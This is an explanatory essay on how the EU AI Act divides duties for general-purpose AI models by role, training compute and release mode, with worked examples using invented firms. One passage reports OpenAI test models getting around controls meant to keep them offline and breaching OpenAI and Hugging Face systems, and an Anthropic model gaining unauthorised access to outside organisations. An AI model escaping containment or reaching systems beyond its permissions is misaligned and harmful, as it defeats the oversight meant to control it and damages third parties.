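# How the EU AI Act divides duties for general-purpose AI models by role and by mode of release

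## Models, systems and the roles the Act recognises

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to anyone who supplies AI on the EU market, including suppliers outside the Union. It has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are working products, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. General-purpose AI models are the large trained networks inside many of those products, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

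The Act classifies a system's risk mostly by how the system is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists four levels, from most to least serious: banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses; limited-risk uses; and everything else, which the Act leaves almost unregulated. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is high-risk, while software that uses the same underlying technology to sort holiday photographs normally would not be.

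The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had only this ladder of uses. The chapter on models came from the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The difficulty they faced was that a law that sorts products by purpose is hard to apply to a component with no particular purpose. One language model can end up in a hiring tool, a tutoring app and a search engine, and the firms that build those products usually did not train it and cannot see how it was made. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), "the Guidelines", give much the same justification, which is that model providers have a particular responsibility because so many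 products depend on their models, and because the firms downstream need to understand a model both to build on it and to meet their own legal duties.

### One model, four companies

Article 3 of the Act defines most of the roles. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but kept the core definitions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, gives the definition of a general-purpose AI model in the same words the Commission quoted a year earlier.

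A model's provider is any person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. For example, if an invented developer, Alder, trains a language model and offers it to European customers under its own name, Alder is the provider. On the Commission's reading, Alder would also be the provider if it hired a contractor to train the model and then placed it on the market. If Alder uploads the model to a repository that another company hosts, Alder remains the provider and the host does not become one.

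A second firm, Birch, fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of Dutch CVs and job adverts. Article 3 defines no role for Birch. The Commission fills the gap with the term "downstream modifier", meaning someone who changes a model but is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only when the change is significant, and its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Birch's fine-tuning used far less than that, so Birch has no duties as a model provider.

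Cedar takes Birch's version and adds a database of applicants, a set of scoring instructions and a screen for recruiters. It sells the result as a tool that ranks candidates. Cedar is the provider of an AI system. Because it integrates a model into that system, it is also a "downstream provider" under Article 3, a term that is easy to confuse with "downstream modifier". Cedar's product is high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems like this one start on 2 December 2027.

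The last company, a supermarket chain called Dogwood, uses the tool to choose whom to interview. Dogwood is a deployer, which is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. An applicant who asks a chatbot at home to polish a cover letter has no deployer's duties.

Companies often hold several roles at once, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Suppose Alder launches a chatbot built on its own model. It is then the provider of both a model and a system, and owes both sets of duties. It is also a "downstream provider", because the definition expressly includes firms that build on their own models. If Alder's personnel department then uses the chatbot to screen job applicants, Alder becomes a deployer as well. A company's roles depend on what it does with each product, so a lawyer has to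 assess each product separately.

### Training compute and the 10^23 indicator

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release. Developers cannot easily check a model against a phrase like "significant generality", so the Commission added a numerical criterion based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

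Training a neural network consists of adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, over and over again in response to data. Language models read that data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total quantity of arithmetic that this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a standard language model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a common estimate is:

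C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

Suppose Alder's model has 70 billion parameters and Alder trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission accepts estimates like this one, based on the model's architecture, as well as estimates based on the hardware the developer used. It asks for accuracy within 30% of the reported figure. For Alder, that margin runs from about 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so even the upper end is below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic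 risk.

Which compute counts depends on the purpose of the count. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts cumulatively and includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discarded. If Alder had spent another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on producing such data, its cumulative total would be 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission excludes test runs, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A small model's total can therefore leave out the compute behind much of its ability.

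Under the indicator, a model is probably a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this threshold as typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula above, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Alder's model, which has seventy times as many parameters, reached the threshold after about 240 billion tokens, less than 2% of the way through its training.

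An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22, ten times lower. The Commission raised it because the smaller models among its reference examples had come from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the law should cover. The Future of Life Institute's explainer *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (April 2025) still gives the draft figure.

The definition in Article 3 overrides both parts of the indicator. The Guidelines describe several models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that can each do only one kind of task: transcribe speech, generate music from lyrics, sharpen images, play chess or model the weather. None of them is a general-purpose AI model, although several can generate text or speech and so meet the indicator. Conversely, a model with 3 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10^22 FLOP to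 train, slightly below the threshold, but it is still a general-purpose AI model if it competently performs a wide range of tasks, perhaps because it learned from a much larger model. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems but is vague about the boundary between them. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Read alone, this definition nearly describes a bare model. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". The main guidance is in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which states that a model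 needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for better definitions. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems or closely related terms and 43 of AI models. Many of the model definitions described a model only by its place in a system. Most of the regulatory definitions were based on texts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that published influential AI principles in 2019, and kept the ambiguities of those texts. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

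Cedar, for example, might want its tool to weigh gaps in employment more heavily. It could fine-tune the model on suitable examples, or add a sentence to the written instructions that the tool gives the model with every application. The recruiter might not notice any difference between the two. Under the proposed definitions, though, fine-tuning changes the model, while the added sentence changes only the system, so the one-third rule could matter only if Cedar fine-tunes.

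The paper describes three disputes in which the boundary between model and system came up. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the app rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the app had elicited the output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, which did not address the data already absorbed into the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model separate from its database of faces. These cases are thin evidence about the AI Act, since none arose under it and only the AlienChat ruling depended on which component caused the harm. Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy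 law mainly explain why Clearview could continue operating in most of the United States but not in the EU.

The July 2026 amendments raise a similar problem. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban applies to systems, but the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible measures, along with content filters and abuse detection. Data cleaning and refusal training are done on the model. A firm like Cedar, building on a model that someone else trained, can add a filter but cannot clean the training data. The recital asks only for measures that are reasonable for the specific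 system, so Cedar probably does not have to clean that data, but it remains unclear how much of the work each provider must do.

### What binds, what guides and what is voluntary

The Guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Act does, in the version that has applied since the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*), and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. A provider may therefore dispute the 10^23 indicator or the one-third rule, and may be right. But the Commission is the sole enforcer of the model rules and has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so most companies will treat the Guidelines as if they were law until a court rules otherwise.

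The European Commission does not seem to have revised its *Guidelines on scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines' page is dated 18 July 2025 and showed no later version in May 2026. Mayer Brown dates the text to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. Because these dates contradict each other and the firm describes the same 10^23 indicator as in 2025, a dating mistake seems more likely than a new version. The July 2025 version is the best guide to the Commission's position in December 2026, although the Commission can amend or withdraw it whenever it sees a need.

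The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Model providers that sign and follow it have a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, while those that do not sign must do so by other means and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can do that. According to the European Parliament note, the Commission had not yet requested any for models by October 2026.

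The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left the timetable for models alone:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties of model providers began to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a recall from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover below €500 million.
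- **2 August 2027:** providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

The last deadline still applies if a provider later changes its own model, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Alder released its model in June 2025 and retrained parts of it in 2026, it would still have until August 2027 to comply. If it had released the model in September 2025, the duties would have applied at once.

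Enforcement has begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which is written from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents such providers. By late November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

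Now that fines are possible, it matters where the Act draws its lines. It uses criteria that an official can check: total training compute, the name on a product, its intended use and the terms of a licence. A model's hazard, meaning the harm it could do in a given setting, depends on its capabilities, who can access it and which safeguards remain in place. Do the legal lines fall where the hazard changes?

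## Which ways of releasing a model bring it under the Act

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model becomes its provider only if it also places the model on the EU market. The Act's text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, still defines this as "the first making available" of the model on the Union market, which means the first supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free.

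A model enters the market only once, when it is first supplied. If Alder sells API access in March and launches an app built on the same model in June, it places the model on the market in March.

Article 2, as Better Regulation reproduces it, covers providers that place models on the market in the Union, whether they are established there or in a third country. An American company with no European office becomes a provider when it first sells API access to a customer in Spain. The case is less clear for a website that Europeans can reach but whose owner has never looked for European customers. In the legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) considers it an open question how courts and regulators will interpret "on the Union market".

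The Act does not define "commercial activity". The Commission's Guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, which uses the phrase for supplying goods in a business-related context. According to the Blue Guide, a non-profit can also act commercially, depending on how regularly it supplies products, what the products are like and what it intends. Supplying a model for free can also count as commercial activity. Pistillo points out that the EU's 2024 product liability directive is more lenient. One of its recitals treats free and open-source software from non-profits as outside a business context unless they supply it commercially, for example in exchange for money or personal data. Article 3 of the Act has no such rule for models.

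### The same trigger for every channel

Recital 97 lists four ways to place a model on the market: libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 97*). An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers. The European Commission expanded the list to nine examples, which fall into four groups by what people outside the company receive.

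| What outsiders get | The Commission's examples | Where the weights usually are |
|---|---|---|
| A product with the model inside | Chatbot on a website; mobile app from an app store | On the provider's servers, or on the user's phone if the model is small |
| Hosted access | API; cloud computing service | On the servers of the provider or a cloud company |
| A copy of the model | Software library or package; download from a public repository; physical copy; copy on a customer's own infrastructure | With the customer, or with anyone who downloads them |
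| No access | Certain internal processes | On the company's own servers |

In each of the first three groups, the legal test is whether the company has supplied the model in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". So Alder becomes a provider whether it publishes its weights, charges for access by the token or builds the model into a free homework app.

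This uniformity prevents some obvious ways of avoiding the Act. If the Act had covered only models that customers can download, the developers of the best-known chatbots could have avoided it by not releasing their weights. A test based on payment would have left out free chatbots and most open models. Developers also cannot avoid the model rules by selling only finished products, because recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system.

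The drawback is that a model is placed on the market only once, while its developer can change the release mode later. Suppose Alder offered its model through an API in June 2025 and publishes the weights in December 2026. Anyone can then copy the model, train away its refusals and run it out of Alder's sight. But Alder had already placed the model on the market in 2025, so publishing the weights does not seem to count as a new placing, and Alder would keep the August 2027 deadline for older models. If its licence met the conditions of the open-source exemption, publication would even remove some of its duties. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to address the change under its continuing duty to assess and reduce risks, because the market definition does not cover it.

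### Models that arrive inside someone else's product

Developers often supply a model to another company, which builds the product that Europeans use. If the first customer is in the EU, the developer places the model on the market by supplying it. The customer may become the provider of the finished system, but does not take over the developer's duties for the model.

The provider is harder to identify when a model is first supplied outside the EU. Suppose Elm, an invented developer in Singapore, licenses its model to Fir, a software company in Tokyo, and Fir launches a translation app built on it in France. The European Commission considers that the model enters the EU market with the app and that Elm is the model's provider, even if Elm has never dealt with a European customer. The stated aim is for every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. Without this rule,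 a developer could make its first sale abroad and leave customers to bring the model into Europe.

Elm can avoid the provider role by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover the model's distribution and use in the Union, including its integration into systems intended for the EU. If Fir launches in France anyway, Fir becomes the provider of the model as well as of the app. A contract that forbids Fir to resell the model in Europe but does not mention apps would not be enough. A licence that bars European companies from using the weights but lets Europeans use products built on them would probably not be enough either.

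It seems reasonable to give the role to the company that chose to enter the market, but Fir may be unable to do what the role requires. It would have to describe training it did not carry out and summarise data it has never seen, so in practice it would need Elm's help or a different model.

The exclusion rule also fits poorly with Article 3 of the Act, which defines a model's provider as someone who develops the model or has it developed. Fir did neither. Since the rule comes from the non-binding Guidelines, Fir could argue in court that it is only a system provider. If it won, nobody would owe the model duties for a model that people in France use every day, and judges would probably try to avoid that result.

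### Sites that only store models

Many developers publish weights on a repository such as Hugging Face, a website that stores models and lets others download them. The host is not the model's provider. The Act also places duties on importers and distributors, but the European Commission's *Article 3* defines those roles only for AI systems, so a site that stores only model weights is neither.

A host could become a distributor if it offers complete AI systems for download, such as a chatbot with its interface. It could become a system provider if it builds its own chatbot on an uploaded model and puts its name on the chatbot. The case is less clear if the host runs an uploaded model for customers through an API, but it would probably not become the model's provider, because the uploader has already made the first supply.

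Some uploaded models come from loose collaborations of volunteers, universities and companies. The European Commission usually treats the project's coordinator, or else the collaboration itself, as the provider, and decides case by case. If the uploader is anonymous and nobody coordinated the work, the AI Office may have no one to hold responsible, because the Act's model rules do not make the host responsible in the provider's place.

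### Selected partners and research releases

A developer may give a powerful model to a few companies before, or instead of, releasing it to everyone. Supplying it to even one customer in the EU brings the model under the Act, whether or not the customer signs a confidentiality agreement. The Guidelines refer to supplying a model to "a downstream actor", in the singular, and one of their examples is a copy on a customer's own infrastructure.

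The developer's best counter-argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model is on the market. If Alder lends an unfinished model to two European banks for a month so they can look for faults, it can argue that it is still testing. That argument weakens if the banks use the model on their customers' files, and it would be hard to sustain if they paid for the service and relied on it. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines limits how long such a trial can last or how many testers it can have.

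The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research before they are placed on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so it can apply even after a model is in use.

Suppose a university trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and publishes the weights so that others can study it. Training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. It is doubtful that the research exemption in Article 2(6) applies. Hacker, Engel and Mauer, whom Pistillo cites, argue that a public release probably does not have research as its sole purpose, and anyone can use published weights for any purpose. Recital 109 is worded more broadly and excuses people who develop or use models for scientific research, but Pistillo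 doubts that it can widen the exemption, since EU courts do not let a recital override an article.

The university has a better argument under the definition of placing a model on the market. A single release for study is arguably not a commercial activity, in which case the university never placed the model on the market. The Commission seems sympathetic, since it raised its compute threshold partly to leave out research models from academic groups. A company that publishes a "research preview" under its own brand would find this argument harder to make, because the release promotes its business. A research-only licence might help show that a release is not commercial, but it would also disqualify the model from the open-source exemption.

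When companies do research on their own models, it is hard to tell scientific research from product development. Recital 25 protects product-oriented research only until the resulting model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. Similarly, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while improving the use of chips in training would be product research. Pistillo concedes that scale is an uncertain guide, since some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

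### Models that stay inside the company

The Commission's ninth example is a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Commission considers such a model placed on the market if its internal use is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or affects the rights of individuals in the EU. Alder's use of an unreleased model to sort job applicants in Dublin would meet this test, because the sorting affects the applicants' rights. Using the model to book meeting rooms would not. Using it to write the code of a commercial chatbot is borderline, depending on how strictly one reads "essential".

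The test in the Guidelines comes from recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds a third condition: the model must not pose systemic risk. That condition would rule out the exemption for a company's most capable models.

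Pistillo considers the strongest argument for coverage to be how companies use these models. A model alone is of little use to employees, so the company connects it to tools, code and data, for example as a coding agent. This creates an AI system, which the company puts into service when its staff start using it. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, similarly warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they keep it in-house.

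The wording of the articles supports the other side. Article 2 covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but covers models only when a company places them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the definitions together leave a gap for unreleased models. Geography is also a problem. There is at least some use in the Union if Alder's employees in Dublin use the agent, but it is hard to find any if all of the work takes place in California.

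This uncertainty began to matter in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to keep them offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that two models attacked Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and a research model available only inside the company, which was the main driver.

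Sol is easier to bring under the Act than the internal model, because a model on the EU market remains subject to the rules when its provider tests it. The internal model was undergoing the kind of testing that Article 2(8) excludes, and OpenAI had not supplied it to customers. The argument for covering it would be stronger if OpenAI's European staff also used it in their daily work. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require reports of future ones.

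OpenAI told the AI Office what had happened. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent a formal request for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The office also questioned Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents, and a request for information does not settle the question.

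The AI Office has stronger grounds to apply the Act to an unreleased model if the developer plans to release it. The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and a provider that expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A company that never intends to release the model can argue that it is not a provider and owes no notification. By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo notes.

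## What a model provider must do, and what systemic risk adds

Once Alder places its model on the EU market, Article 53(1) gives it four duties. Article 54 adds one for providers based outside the Union. These duties apply to every general-purpose AI model, though open-source releases can be exempt from some of them.

| Provision | What the provider must have | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
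| Article 53(1)(b) | Information for companies that want to build the model into their systems | Those companies |
| Article 53(1)(c) | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody by default, though the AI Office can ask about it |
| Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the content used for training | The public |
| Article 54 | An authorised representative in the EU, for providers from outside it | The AI Office, which can deal with the representative |

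The technical documentation describes how Alder trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluations. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the origin of the data and the training compute. Integrators such as Cedar get different documentation, meant to help them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content for that documentation and does not include the training compute, so Cedar may never learn that figure.

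EU copyright law lets rights holders reserve their works from text and data mining, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Alder's copyright policy must cover how it finds and complies with these reservations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law firm note, explains that the public summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template. In August 2026, a year after the duty began to apply, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had disclosed only sketchy information about their training data, or none.

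Alder needs separate documentation for each model and must update it for as long as the model is in use, but one copyright policy can cover all its models. The European Commission says providers need not retrain a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025, or make it unlearn data, where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify not doing so.

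These duties concern only information and copyright, so a provider could meet them all and still release a model with no safeguards. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also look for dangerous capabilities and address them.

### The four added duties

Providers of models with systemic risk owe everything above and four more duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

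- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, and the provider has to document it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether the risks come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
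- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures.
- They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks and theft.

Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the Union market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The effect on the market can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this list omits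 discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. The Code does tell signatories to consider such harms when they look for further risks, but Hacker et al. doubt that providers will give them much attention.

The AI Office reads "serious incident" broadly. The term includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so if a thief copies Alder's weights, Alder has to report the theft even if nobody has used the copy yet. The same applies if the model copies its own weights to an outside server. For other incidents, the office uses the Act's list for AI systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An event counts even if the model led to it only indirectly.

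Article 55 uses terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", leaving the Code, future standards and eventually the courts to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission suggests that a provider that rejects the Code identify the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. A provider that signs only some chapters benefits only from those chapters. Following the Code can also reduce a fine.

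### How a model enters the upper tier

A general-purpose AI model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A 70-billion-parameter model like Alder's would reach that figure after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

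A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when it knows, or can reasonably foresee, that it will cross the compute threshold. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to keep checking it afterwards. If Alder first planned to use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and later decided to use another 4 × 10^24 for private synthetic data, the total would cross the threshold, and Alder would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision.

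The 30% margin for estimates makes the threshold less exact. A developer could in good faith estimate 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and not notify, even though the true total was 1.2 × 10^25. It would have to keep a record of its assumptions, which the AI Office could request.

When Alder notifies the Commission, it can contest the classification by arguing that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this, preferably with actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so a model at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one at 10^26. Alder must meet the added duties while it waits for an answer. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end when Alder hears of the decision, but Alder has to notify the Commission again if the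 facts change substantially.

In the European Commission's view, a provider cannot use safeguards to contest its model's classification as posing systemic risk, because a model with high-impact capabilities still poses such risks when its provider has mitigated them or plans to. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it, and that a highly capable model with near-perfect guardrails might not. Article 52(2) gives their reading some support, since it lets a provider point to the model's "specific characteristics". But if good safeguards took a model out of the systemic-risk tier, its provider would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them, and the duty to notify again would help only after the provider had weakened them.

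On the Commission's reading, a model's tier depends on what the model can do, regardless of the setting. A model behind a closely monitored API is in the same tier as an identical model that anyone can download. Release mode matters only later, when the provider works out which risks to reduce and how.

Designation gives the Commission more room to consider the setting in which a model is used. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. Two further criteria measure reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and the Commission can also count registered end-users. These counts suit hosted access better than open weights, which people can often download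 without registering. Reach alone would probably not be enough for designation, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must meet the added duties as soon as it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. If a model crosses the threshold and its provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model qualified.

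Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*). It is unclear whether the Commission had published this list or designated any model by early December 2026. There is also no clear sign that it has changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which it could do by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Without a list, outsiders have to rely on what providers disclose or estimate the compute themselves.

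### Training compute as a proxy for hazard

The argument for the compute threshold has three premises, each partly true: that models trained with more compute are more capable, that more capable models are more hazardous, and that general ability is the kind of ability that matters.

Compute tracks capability among models of the same period. It depends on a model's size and the amount of data used to train it, and developers usually get a better model by increasing both. Compute is a less reliable guide across several years because methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would then take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026, and the presumption would not cover it.

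Whether this is a flaw depends on what the tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will move. By that standard, a model that only matches the best of 2024 does not belong in the tier in 2026. But if a model could help someone attack a hospital's network in 2024, it can probably still do so two years later, unless the hospital's defences have improved. Newer models can therefore push older ones out of the tier even though the older models' risks have not changed, which Hacker and colleagues call a moving target problem.

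In practice the presumption may instead keep too many models in the tier. The threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, so an ageing model above it remains in the tier, and the Guidelines describe no procedure for its provider to contest the classification years later. A new model well behind the leaders also enters if its training used enough compute. In 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and it counted only a handful of companies with models in the tier. Under Recital 111, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and add benchmarks. According to JRC (2025), the Commission's research centre, a pool of outside experts has written six reports on how to classify models, one of them on compute thresholds.

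Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", further weakens the link between compute and capability. Suppose Alder trains a parent with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It then trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion that the parent generated and Alder keeps private.

| Compute | FLOP | Does it count towards the student's total? |
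|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens with the parent | 4 × 10^24 | Yes, because the data is private |
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^23 | Yes |

The student's total is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold and a twentieth of the parent's total. If Alder published the synthetic data, the student's total would fall to 4.8 × 10^23. If the parent had generated all 10 trillion tokens and Alder had kept them private, generating them would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, putting the student over the threshold. Totals for students of the same size can thus differ by a factor of more than 40, even though publishing the data doesn't change what a student learns from it.

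Alder's student model might still share its parent's classification under the Guidelines, if it counts as a version of the parent. The Guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly and mention distillation among the techniques that make it harder to tell where one model ends and another begins. However, the student had a large training run of its own, which suggests that it is a new model, and the Guidelines do not resolve the question.

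A student model that matched the capabilities of the most advanced models would count as a systemic-risk model however little compute was used to train it, because Article 51 classifies models by capability and the compute threshold only creates a presumption. Its provider would owe all four added duties. But the European Commission currently ties the duty to notify to compute alone, so the provider would not have to report the model, and the AI Office would have to discover its capabilities without that notice.

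How much a model's capability affects its danger depends on the kind of harm. Hacker and colleagues give examples of serious harm from older or weaker AI, such as image models that produce fake nude pictures of real people and outdated bank software that keeps failing. They conclude, reluctantly, that the Act treats a risk as systemic only if the most advanced models make it significantly worse, which excludes dangers that are equally severe with older models. Article 55 may be the wrong remedy for the widespread harm that weaker models can do. The Act now bans systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, whatever model they contain.

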